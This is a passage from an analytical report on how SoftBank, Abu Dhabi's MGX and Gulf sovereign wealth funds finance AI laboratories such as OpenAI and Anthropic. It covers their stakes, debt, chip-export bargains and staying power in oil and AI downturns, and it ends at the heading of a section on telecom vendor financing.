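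Its developer, SB Energy, is building sites for OpenAI in Texas and in Ohio, where Nvidia has guaranteed part of the leases.

SoftBank spent heavily on these projects before it had tenants for all of them. One SoftBank subsidiary had paid $9.5bn in advance for power equipment, and by November SoftBank had written off $2.9bn of that because its plans had changed. It expects the Ohio project to repay $5.6bn of the remainder by the end of 2027.

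SoftBank's energy business has also granted warrants on its own shares as incentives under data-centre leases. SoftBank valued its obligation under them at ¥1.05tn (about $6.5bn) in June. If the warrants went to OpenAI, as seems likely, SoftBank is giving its tenant a stake in the landlord in return for a long lease, much as AMD used warrants to win OpenAI's chip orders.

A serious setback at OpenAI would therefore reduce the value of SoftBank's shares, could lead its lenders to ask for cash, and might force SB Energy to find new tenants. Nvidia's guarantee would cover some of the lost rent in Ohio, but SoftBank has no comparable protection for its shares.

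### What Son wants

Son describes the OpenAI stake as both a financial investment and a way to strengthen his other companies. In SoftBank Group's 2025 report, he called it "a bold investment decision" and said OpenAI's growth would help make Arm more valuable. SoftBank also has a joint venture with OpenAI, SB OAI Japan, that sells AI tools to Japanese companies.

The benefit to Arm could be large. SoftBank's Arm shares were worth about $327bn in June, so if an OpenAI investment raised Arm's value by 1%, SoftBank would gain about $3.3bn. That gain alone would justify the hypothetical $10bn stake to an investor with a required return of 15%. But, as with a supplier's sales, the gain counts only if SoftBank's money caused it, and SoftBank has published nothing that would show whether it did.

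SoftBank Group's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026) describes the company as a "strategic investment holding company", but gives its aim as maximising net asset value, the value of its holdings minus its debt. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, told investors in August that it "is an investment company", according to AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. Even the expected benefit to Arm would reach SoftBank as a higher share price.

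At the June 2026 shareholder meeting, Son set a target of ¥1 quadrillion in net asset value by 2042, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). That is about 14 times the current figure and would require growth of roughly 18% a year for 16 years. Nobody who accepted low returns would choose this target, although a target is not the same as a required return. Son also said that achieving artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was the main challenge and opportunity of the next decade. If he believes OpenAI will achieve it, he can justify investing at a $730bn valuation on financial grounds alone.

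His choice of laboratory is harder to explain that way. Son told an audience in Tokyo on 18 November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank had already begun investing in OpenAI. An investor interested only in returns might have wanted shares in both, especially when nobody knew which would do better. Son may have valued the partnership with OpenAI, or been confident that it would win.

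On balance, SoftBank looks less like a strategic investor than a return-seeking one with unusual optimism and tolerance for risk. It gets some strategic benefits from the investment, but they are less direct than a cloud provider's sales and may be small compared with the expected gain on the shares. Son's earlier bets also suggest that he accepts large losses in pursuit of very large gains. He made a fortune on the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and lost heavily on the office company WeWork.

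### Could SoftBank support OpenAI in a downturn?

SoftBank would have a strong reason to support OpenAI's valuation. If OpenAI sold new shares at a price 20% below the $1.25tn valuation, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $32bn less. If SoftBank prevented this by buying $5bn of new shares at the old price when they were worth $4bn, it would overpay by $1bn but avoid reporting a much larger loss. It might also avoid a demand for cash from its lenders. The overpayment would keep OpenAI funded but would not make it more valuable.

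SoftBank's debt would make such support difficult. Its finance costs reached ¥461.9bn (about $2.9bn) in the September quarter, partly because it repaid the bridge loan early, and OpenAI is burning cash, so it is unlikely to pay dividends that would help cover them. The two-year bank loan, the OpenAI-linked loan and the Arm loan, which total about $47bn, all fall due in August or September 2028. OpenAI expects the money it raised in March 2026 to run out in 2028 too, so it may need SoftBank's help when SoftBank has to refinance.

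Investors have become more cautious. SoftBank's shares fell by more than half between their June peak and November, according to ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026), and the cost of insuring its debt reached a four-year high. Rolf Bulk of the research firm Futurum told Reuters that SoftBank might "have to stop investing". Selling new shares instead of borrowing would be expensive, because even in June, near the peak, SoftBank's market value was less than half of its own estimate of its net assets.

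SoftBank argues that it has plenty to sell and many banks willing to lend. More than 30 financial institutions joined the bridge loan, which SoftBank repaid six months early. Its "cash position" in September was $32bn, including bonds and undrawn credit lines. It also owns shares in Intel and in ByteDance, TikTok's parent. In June its Arm shares were worth more than 16 times the loan against them, so SoftBank would still have assets to sell even if Arm's price fell a long way.

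After S&P lowered its outlook, SoftBank pointed to its "proven record of managing our financial foundation under stress". Its own figures support the claim. Although technology shares slumped in 2022, SoftBank cut its loan-to-value ratio from 21.6% at the end of 2021 to 8.0% in June 2023 by selling much of its Alibaba stake and sharply reducing new investment. That was reassuring for its lenders but not for start-ups that needed more money, and OpenAI could face the same cut in investment in another slump.

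## MGX: Abu Dhabi's stakes in rival laboratories

MGX is an investment firm that Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up to buy into AI. Whereas SoftBank chose one laboratory, MGX holds shares in three that compete with each other: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in early 2026. MGX also owns data centres in the US and the Gulf. Abu Dhabi needs American permission to import the best AI chips, so it may be investing partly to help secure that permission.

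### Who runs it

Abu Dhabi decided in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, that it needed a dedicated AI investor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The emirate's council for AI and advanced technology established MGX in March 2024, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025) from the state news agency, WAM. The founding partners were Mubadala, a state fund with about $385bn, and G42, an Emirati AI and cloud company.

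Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX. He is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is vice-chairman, and Peng Xiao, who runs G42, is also a director. MGX calls itself a private investment firm, but its origin and chairman make it a sovereign investor.

The board reviews and endorses the large investments. A New York office staffed with veterans of venture capital and private equity helps find them, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*. The board's chairman, by contrast, is responsible for national security. WAM's accounts of the meetings give commercial reasons for the investments, such as revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but WAM is a state news agency and would be unlikely to report any other reasons.

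### The stakes, round by round

| Laboratory | Round | Size of the whole round | Valuation | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2025 | Up to $40bn | $300bn | Added to an earlier stake |
| OpenAI | Employees' share sale, October 2025 | $6.6bn | $500bn | Fourth follow-on |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Co-lead, fifth follow-on |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Co-lead, adding to an earlier stake |
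| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Participant |
| Anthropic | Listing, November 2026 | $81bn from the public | About $1.5tn at the $83 offer price | Added shares |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20bn | – | Follow-on, now SpaceX shares |

The follow-on investments appear in two reports on MGX's board meetings, WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) and Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Both give the size of each round but not how much MGX put in.

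MGX's investments are probably modest next to what the laboratories spend. It planned to invest around $10bn a year across all its holdings, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. That is less than a quarter of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, so at that pace MGX could not fund even one laboratory alone. It can make a funding round easier to fill, because a large co-lead may reassure other investors.

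MGX's six investments in OpenAI are weak evidence of loyalty. Each purchase in the table came at a higher valuation than the one before, so MGX has not yet had to decide whether to support a laboratory whose value has fallen.

### Data centres on the same balance sheet

MGX joined BlackRock's infrastructure arm and other partners in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest US operators, for about $40bn. Kruppa and Gardizy, in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*, report that MGX would be Aligned's biggest shareholder. The partners have since completed the purchase and committed another $5bn to expand Aligned, according to Gulf News. MGX's portfolio also includes the North American business of Vantage Data Centers and the Emirati operator Khazna, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors*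 (2026).

In France, MGX is developing a campus with Nvidia, the state bank Bpifrance and the laboratory Mistral. The partners first planned 1.4 gigawatts and now hope for up to 3 gigawatts across the country. Mistral gets priority access to the computers.

A data-centre owner collects rent from any laboratory that leases its capacity, even one that is falling behind its rivals. MGX's shares in SpaceX put it in a similar position. According to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), MGX's board noted in October that SpaceX was earning more from leasing out computing capacity. One of SpaceX's tenants is Anthropic, in which MGX also owns shares.

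### Answering to outside investors

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had raised $49bn for its first fund, $4bn above its target. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that the money came from regional sovereign funds, pension funds and other large institutions, and describes this as a reversal for an emirate that had long exported its own capital. The fund is a limited partnership, according to the regulator's register, ADGM's *MGX Fund I LP*. In such a partnership the investors put up most of the money and the manager chooses what to buy, normally for a fee and a share of the profits. The manager usually has to sell the investments and pay the investors back by a set date.

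This weakens one reason to expect a state fund to stay invested longer than others, which is that it has no deadlines or outside backers. A pension fund in the partnership wants its money back and can decline to join the next fund. MGX's board seems to have this in mind, since in October it discussed selling some holdings to give investors "early liquidity".

Outside money could also have the opposite effect. The hypothetical $10bn stake is worth only about $7.0bn to an investor requiring a 15% return, so Abu Dhabi would need at least $3.0bn of strategic benefit to justify buying it alone. If outsiders supplied 60% of the money, they would bear $1.8bn of the $3.0bn shortfall and receive none of the strategic benefit, so Abu Dhabi would need only $1.2bn. At least until the outsiders noticed, a manager who put the emirate's aims first would make more such deals.

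Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much of the $49bn comes from outside Abu Dhabi. The regional sovereign funds could include some of Abu Dhabi's own. The emirate can also invest alongside the fund on terms that outside investors do not get.

### Chips and the promise to build in America

The US has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE since October 2023. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department said the UAE had promised in return to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to tighten safeguards against the diversion of American technology. That November the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

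Matching the full 5 gigawatts would cost about $205bn at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41bn a gigawatt. The UAE had already made a much vaguer promise in March 2025 to invest $1.4tn in the US over ten years. MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio in the US, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

The documented exchange is therefore chips in return for investment in American data centres. Buying and expanding Aligned fits this well. Shares in laboratories do not obviously count, since the department described a promise about buildings and computing power. MGX may still have hoped that the stakes would earn goodwill in Washington, but this is an inference. G42 had also made concessions unrelated to laboratory shares. Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work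 with both sides.

G42 is building the first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, in which OpenAI is a partner. The project gives Abu Dhabi a large local computing centre and OpenAI capacity that it does not have to build.

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi:

- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's most advanced models.
- The emirate's government will turn its rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check permit applications. A pilot is already running on food imports.
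- Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments.
- G42's subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools.

OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, including MGX, when it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026). The official statement gave no contract values. Altman made the trip amid fears of a US attack on Iran. ExxonMobil and Chevron had cancelled their executives' visits because of those fears, but BP and Eni still sent theirs.

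The contracts are plausibly linked to the fundraising, but they are a weak example of a strategic benefit. They make Abu Dhabi a customer, and OpenAI sells its models to almost any large customer that can pay. They would count as a strategic benefit only if ADNOC or the government got something that a buyer without shares could not. Running the models in data centres inside the UAE may qualify, since a government might value that control highly. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the food-imports pilot already works this way.

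| What Abu Dhabi obtains | What it provides | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for American chips | Matching data centres in the US, protections against diversion | The US government announced it |
| The first phase of the 5-gigawatt campus | A site and construction by G42 | The partners announced it |
| OpenAI's models, run inside the UAE | Payment of undisclosed size | Signed agreements |
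| Chips or models in return for laboratory shares | MGX's stakes | Inferred from timing |

MGX invested $2bn in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2025. In May that year, Reuters reported that MGX would pay with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a business in which Donald Trump's family has an interest. The New York Times later examined that deal alongside the chip agreement and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

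### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic at first ruled out taking money from the Gulf, on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). When the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, CNBC reported, but a company linked to Mubadala still bought about $500m of the shares. Anthropic received no cash from the sale, because FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling the shares to repay creditors.

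Anthropic reversed its position in July 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message published by Wired that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but he thought that the region had $100bn or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's $13bn round that September, as Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reported, and MGX co-led another round five months later.

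This is unusually direct evidence that sovereign money can prolong a race, because the head of a laboratory gave this as his reason for accepting the money. He may have overestimated the need, since sixteen months later investors asked for almost seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered the public. But by then Gulf funds had helped pay for some of the growth that attracted those investors.

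Amodei also warned that the hope of further investment could give Gulf funders a kind of soft power over the company. Funders can have this influence without voting rights, and its strength depends on how badly a laboratory needs more money. Anthropic had so much cash after its listing that MGX had little leverage over it. OpenAI was in a weaker position when Altman flew to Abu Dhabi.

### Votes, seats and American law

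MGX has no publicly known board seat at any of the three laboratories, and its voting power must be small. A gain of $20bn means its Anthropic stake was worth at least $20bn, or 206m shares at the closing price of $97.17. That is about 1.6% of the roughly 13.1bn shares issued, or just over 1% if the total includes shares that could be created from options and notes. Both percentages are too low because they leave out what MGX paid for the shares, but probably not by much more than a percentage point. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, but the founders' special share outweighs all the others on most matters. At the other two laboratories, the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and Musk controls SpaceX.

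Rights to information are harder to judge. Investors who lead a private round commonly receive regular financial reports. Such reports would help MGX decide whether to invest again but would not explain how a model works.

American law discourages anything more. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can block a foreign purchase or attach conditions to it. Since a reform in 2018 its powers have covered minority stakes as well as takeovers, if the company works with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data and the investor gains one of these:

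- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- access to technical information that is not public
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data

The committee generally has no jurisdiction over a fund that buys a small stake and takes none of these rights. Foreigners who invest through a fund with an American manager can be exempt, but ADGM's register lists the manager of MGX's fund in Abu Dhabi. The UAE is also not one of the few allies, such as Britain and Australia, whose investors get lighter treatment. The committee's reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has examined MGX's purchases.

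The law therefore makes it hard to tell why MGX is passive. A fund that cared only about returns would take no board seat and ask for no technical secrets, but so would a fund that wanted both and expected the committee to object.

### Owning three rivals

MGX's investment chief said it backed all three because OpenAI leads with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics, according to Semafor. But OpenAI also competes hard with Anthropic for business customers.

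Spreading risk explains the pattern at least as well. In 2024 or 2025 nobody could be sure which laboratory would do best, so an investor able to buy into several had good reason to do so. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, has done the same with his own money. He bought $50m of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, has added to them since, and also holds stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. He values the Anthropic stake at about $3bn, while Forbes values it at $1.9bn. Sajwani has no chip treaty to negotiate, though his company builds data centres, so he too may have motives other than spreading risk.

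Most of the known deals accompanying MGX's stakes in AI laboratories are with OpenAI. Its Anthropic stake has brought no comparable campus or government contract, and looks more like a financial investment. If MGX were mainly buying access to technology, it would probably have struck such deals with every laboratory in which it holds shares.

Whatever MGX's motive, its portfolio makes it indifferent to which laboratory wins. If it owned 2% of both OpenAI and Anthropic and one took $100bn of value from the other, MGX would gain $2bn and lose $2bn. It would lose only if the two together became less valuable. MGX does not have the votes to make the laboratories compete less fiercely. A shareholder in both might want that, since each spends heavily to win customers from the other, but MGX's data centres earn more when the laboratories spend more.

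### The $20bn gain

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20bn on its Anthropic stake at the close on 19 November 2026, the company's first day of trading. That equals about two-fifths of the fund MGX raised that summer. The shares fell 9% the next day, which would have reduced the stake's value by at least $1.8bn.

The price MGX paid is better evidence of why it invested than the size of its gain. A large gain does not prove an investor's motive, and Microsoft's paper profit on OpenAI does not prove what Microsoft wanted in 2019. *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026) reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's February round alongside investors including Founders Fund, Dragoneer and the Singaporean fund GIC. Investors with no interest in Emirati chip licences accepted the same deal, so MGX needed no strategic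 benefit to justify it. Shares bought in that round were worth roughly four times as much at the November close. The spokesperson also gave a financial explanation, saying that buying across several rounds had kept the average entry valuation attractive.

OpenAI is a harder case, because Abu Dhabi stands to gain more from it than a higher share price. At the start of November OpenAI hoped for a valuation above $1.4tn. A month later it was still trying to fill a smaller round at $1.25tn. MGX's response to the offer is not public, but if Abu Dhabi had cared little about price, OpenAI would probably not have had to lower it.

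## How Gulf funds have behaved in downturns

MGX's record does not show what it would do in a slump, but other Gulf state funds have been through crises. In 2007 and 2008 they bought into Western banks as the financial crisis spread, and since February 2026 they have had to invest through a war that has cut their governments' income. Neither episode was a fall in AI valuations, but they suggest that Abu Dhabi could afford to keep paying through such a fall, while Saudi Arabia's main fund would find it much harder.

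### Buying into Western banks, 2007 to 2009

In November 2007 American banks were losing heavily on mortgages and needed cash. The Gulf funds had cash because oil had risen to almost $100 a barrel.

| Investor | Purchase | Main terms | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | $7.5bn in Citigroup, November 2007 | 11% a year, then shares at $31.83 or more | Tried to cancel the deal |
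| Kuwait Investment Authority | $3bn in Citigroup, January 2008 | 7% a year, with a right to swap into shares | Sold in December 2009 at a $1.1bn profit |
| Qatar's state fund | Barclays shares, June 2008, and more capital in October | 282p a share in June, about 153p in October | Sold some in 2009, kept the rest for over a decade |
| Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed of Abu Dhabi | £3.5bn in Barclays, October 2008 | Part paid 14% a year, part became shares at about 153p | A state company he chaired sold the shares in June 2009 at a profit of about £1.5bn |

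Abu Dhabi and Kuwait invested in Citigroup two months apart, but Kuwait made a profit and Abu Dhabi lost money. In 2009 Citigroup let holders of its preferred shares swap them for ordinary shares at $3.25 each, about a tenth of the original conversion price. Kuwait's $3bn therefore bought about 920m shares instead of 95m. Abu Dhabi's fund, ADIA, had a different contract whose terms did not change, so its $7.5bn bought about 236m shares. These were worth less than $1bn when the first conversions fell due in 2010, with Citigroup trading at roughly $4 a share. Citigroup also paid ADIA 11% a year, or up to $825m, but this covered only part of the loss.

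ADIA did not invest more. In December 2009 it accused Citigroup of fraudulent misrepresentation and asked arbitrators to cancel the deal or award it more than $4bn. It also complained that Citigroup had diluted ADIA's stake by selling preferred shares to others. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2011, and American courts upheld their decision.

Qatar did buy more Barclays shares after its first purchase had lost about a quarter of its value. The second purchase helped the bank avoid a government bailout. But Qatar was well paid for its support. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that Barclays had agreed to pay Qatari investors £322m in fees that it did not properly disclose.

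These funds were willing to invest when many others were frightened, but they charged a great deal for it. That looks like return-seeking by investors with unusually large reserves. A laboratory could not easily offer the same terms. Citigroup was an established bank that governments would not let fail, whereas a laboratory that spends more than it earns would have to pay an 11% coupon out of the money it had just raised.

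Oil then fell from a peak of $147 in July 2008 to below $40 in December, and the Gulf governments had to support their own economies. Kuwait's fund bought local shares and helped to rescue Gulf Bank, which had lost money on derivatives. Qatar's fund agreed to buy up to 20% of the country's listed banks. Abu Dhabi's government put $4.4bn into five of its own banks in February 2009, and in December it provided $10bn to help Dubai with its debts.

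Kuwait also abandoned a foreign commitment in December 2008, when its government, under pressure from parliament, cancelled a $17.4bn petrochemicals venture with the American company Dow Chemical. It later had to pay Dow about $2.2bn in damages. Abu Dhabi's rulers faced no such parliament, and their funds kept buying abroad. In March 2009 the state-controlled investor Aabar paid almost €2bn for 9.1% of the carmaker Daimler.

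### Saudi Arabia turns inward

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs, has to both earn a return and build new industries in Saudi Arabia. It backed Uber and SoftBank's first Vision Fund, and in 2025 it launched Humain, which builds data centres and develops Arabic AI models.

The assets of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) shrank by $10bn in 2025 to about $900bn, the first drop this decade, according to Semafor's *PIF’s assets shrink by $10 billion* (2026). The fund returned minus 4.2% that year, according to The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026). Tim Callen, a former International Monetary Fund official, calculates that it also wrote down its investments by almost $30bn over 2024 and 2025. Global share prices rose by more than 40% in those two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi Arabia’s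 $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis*.

The PIF began to concentrate on domestic investment in 2024, before the war. It has since scaled back Neom, its desert city project, and cut the number of American companies in which it owns shares. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said in June 2026 that the aim was to "bring the world back to Saudi". Soha's *Kinh tế suy giảm, bất ổn leo thang, đại gia Ả rập* reports that the economy minister told CNBC the country was moving from spending at any cost to spending at the right cost.

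Lack of cash probably matters as much as strategy. The government has sharply cut the money it gives the fund, and the fund's debt grew by a quarter in 2025 to nearly $200bn, or 21% of its assets. The consultancy Bain considers 10% to 15% typical for large sovereign funds.

Even so, the fund has kept making large foreign investments. Hindustan Times reports that it put about a tenth of its assets into three American companies: the games maker Electronic Arts, the film company Paramount and SpaceX. The SpaceX shares were worth about $26bn at the end of June, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *صندوق الاستثمارات العامة السعودي يمتلك حصة بـ 26 مليار دولار* (2026). SpaceX owns xAI, so this is the fund's largest known stake in a frontier laboratory, though most of SpaceX's work has little to do with AI.

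### The war that began in February 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026), traffic remained severely restricted about nine months later, and the IMF expected every Gulf economy except Oman's to shrink.

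The damage depended heavily on geography. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that carry oil around the strait, while Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain do not, as ORF Middle East's *The Gulf’s Short-Term Post-Conflict Foreign Policy Goals* explains. Qatar, which depends mainly on liquefied natural gas exports, suffered most. The asset manager BlackRock estimated that Qatar's economy would contract by 9.1% in 2026.

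Saudi oil activity was 20.4% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. The government expects a 2026 budget deficit of 245bn riyals (about $65bn), up from the 165bn it had planned, according to Digi24's *Arabia Saudită susține că e pregătită pentru un conflict de durată*. That is smaller than the 2025 deficit of 277bn riyals, probably because higher oil prices made up for some of the lost exports.

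Within two weeks of the first strikes, a Gulf official told Reuters that three governments were reviewing their foreign investments and might reverse some pledges. The UAE said its plans had not changed, according to Zawya's *UAE says no change to investment plans*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Disappearing Gulf Capital* warned that large American tech companies would be vulnerable if the funds turned to domestic needs.

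Despite the Iran war, Gulf funds committed nearly $54bn in the first half of 2026, a record for the period (Khan, 2026, *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments*). The consultancy Global SWF expects them to invest $136bn over the whole year, their second-highest total. Almost half of their money went to the US (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). Of the five biggest spenders, only Qatar's fund had slowed by June, investing about $2bn less each quarter than before the war (The National, 2026, *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war*).

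The three states' AI investments followed different courses:

- **Saudi Arabia.** Humain announced a $3bn investment in xAI ten days before the war. It also plans a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom with xAI, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). On 1 November the PIF sold 49% of Humain to the state oil company, Aramco, which will put $2.6bn into it this year.
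- **Qatar.** The state fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, invested in Anthropic in 2025 and in xAI in January 2026. In November its AI company, Qai, and the Canadian investor Brookfield agreed to put £2.5bn into a data centre at an English power station. EnterpriseAM's *Already plugged in* (2026) notes that the site already has a grid connection, so the first part could open by early 2028.
- **Abu Dhabi.** MGX bought more shares in OpenAI in March and in Anthropic in May and November.

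MGX may have negotiated its part of the March round before the war, but its purchases in May and November are good evidence that Abu Dhabi can keep buying when its oil income falls.

The sale of part of Humain is harder to interpret. It eased the PIF's shortage of cash, but it hardly changed the country's commitment to AI because the Saudi state controls both buyer and seller. *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Callen as expecting more such deals between public bodies. Humain now depends more directly on Aramco, whose income would fall in an oil slump.

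### What staying power depends on

A fund's size is a poor guide to how long it could support an AI lab. The fund can spend only the cash it collects during the year and the money it raises from assets it can sell quickly, and its government may claim that money first.

| | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of the main state funds | About $900bn | Roughly $550bn | About $1.8tn |
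| Way around Hormuz | Pipeline to the Red Sea | None | Pipeline to Fujairah |
| Oil price that balances the budget | About $90 | About $45 | About $50 for the whole UAE |
| Calls from home | Heavy | Growing while gas exports are blocked | Light for ADIA, heavier for other funds |

The balancing prices are rounded IMF estimates from before the war. Saudi Arabia normally exports around 6.5m barrels of crude a day, so each $10 fall in the price costs it roughly $24bn a year. The balancing price is much less useful when a country cannot ship its oil. Qatar's was the lowest of the three, but a high oil price does not help it while its tankers cannot leave.

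ADIA owns almost nothing in the UAE, so it would need a new mandate to support the local economy, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026). About three-quarters of the PIF's assets are in Saudi Arabia. Many of those businesses still need its money and would be hard to sell in a slump.

Leaders also differ in the losses they can tolerate. Kuwait's parliament helped stop the Dow deal, whereas the Saudi crown prince answers to no elected body. The PIF has propped up Lucid, a loss-making American electric-car maker. But Saudi Arabia withdrew its support from LIV Golf, a competitor to the main American golf tour which also lost money, and LIV filed for bankruptcy in September 2026.

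### A coverage ratio for the Saudi fund

A simple ratio shows whether a fund could pay for a year of AI investment without borrowing or selling assets that are hard to sell:

(L + Y − H) / A

A fund has to borrow, sell other assets or cut spending if the money it must spend at home in a year, plus its AI commitments for that year, exceeds its liquid foreign assets plus its yearly inflow from oil and gas.

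| Input for the PIF | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid foreign assets | $74bn | $37.9bn of US-listed shares in June 2026, plus about $36bn in its treasury at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly inflow | $14bn | A guess: dividends on its roughly 16% of Aramco at the pre-war rate |
| Calls from home | $40bn | The average for 2021 to 2025; that this continues is a guess |
| AI commitments | $6bn | A guess: another $3bn stake like xAI, and about as much for Humain as Aramco is providing |

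The treasury figure is 4% of the assets reported in the Public Investment Fund's *PIF delivers strong revenue and profit growth in 2025* (2026), which also gives the $199bn of domestic investment used in the third row. The estimate may be too high, because it counts all of the treasury as foreign and the fund may have spent some of it on SpaceX shares in the first half of 2026. But it also leaves out any liquid shares the fund holds outside the US.

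The ratio is (74 + 14 − 40) / 6, or 8, but the fund could not pay for eight years because it can spend its liquid assets only once. After the first year it would have $42bn in liquid assets left, and the ratio would fall to 2.7. It would run out of money in the third year because of its domestic spending, which is almost seven times its assumed AI bill. Cutting projects such as Neom would therefore help far more than leaving AI.

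The AI bill could also be much larger. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. That would cost about $123bn, or roughly $30bn a year, at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41bn a gigawatt. Lenders and customers would probably pay for much of it, but if the fund paid for all of it, its ratio would be only 1.6.

### An AI slump, an oil slump or both

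The next table changes the inputs to show how the fund might cope with each kind of slump. In the AI slump, its SpaceX shares lose half their value. In the oil slump, its dividends halve and domestic demands for its money rise by $10bn a year.

| Case | Ratio with a $6bn AI bill | Ratio with a $30bn AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| No slump | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| AI slump alone | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Oil slump alone | 5.2 | 1.0 |
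| Both | 3.0 | 0.6 |

An AI slump without a fall in oil prices would resemble the first months of the banking crisis, when the companies seeking money were in trouble but oil was still rising. Gulf funds could still buy, and might see a bargain, but they could not support every laboratory. Funds in the Middle East and North Africa put about $31bn into all kinds of technology in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *The Gulf’s Two-Track Strategy*. OpenAI alone expects to burn $45bn over the year.

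If only oil slumped, the funds would be under pressure but could still find buyers for their shares. The 2026 war is the closest example. Abu Dhabi kept investing, Qatar slowed down and the PIF looked for cash. The war may not yet have had its full effect. Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing* reports that Diego López, who runs Global SWF, said in the spring that overseas investment would probably slow if the fighting dragged on. Some funds might have to support government budgets, as they did during the pandemic.

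Oil and AI could easily slump together, because a global recession would reduce both demand for oil and the money available for AI. The PIF's shareholdings would then be losing value while its income fell and it had more to pay for at home, so it would probably protect Humain before rescuing a foreign laboratory. Qatar would have less room to spend than in 2008 if it still could not export its gas.

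Abu Dhabi would still have the money to invest in AI during a downturn. MGX plans to spend about $10bn a year, less than 1% of ADIA's $1.1tn, although the emirate would have to decide to use its savings for this. Oil had already fallen by more than half when Sheikh Mansour invested in Barclays, so a slump in both oil and markets would not necessarily keep Abu Dhabi away. But his deal offered a low share price and a high fixed income, and the shares were put up for sale within seven months.

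## Telecom equipment makers that lent to their customers, 1998 to 2002

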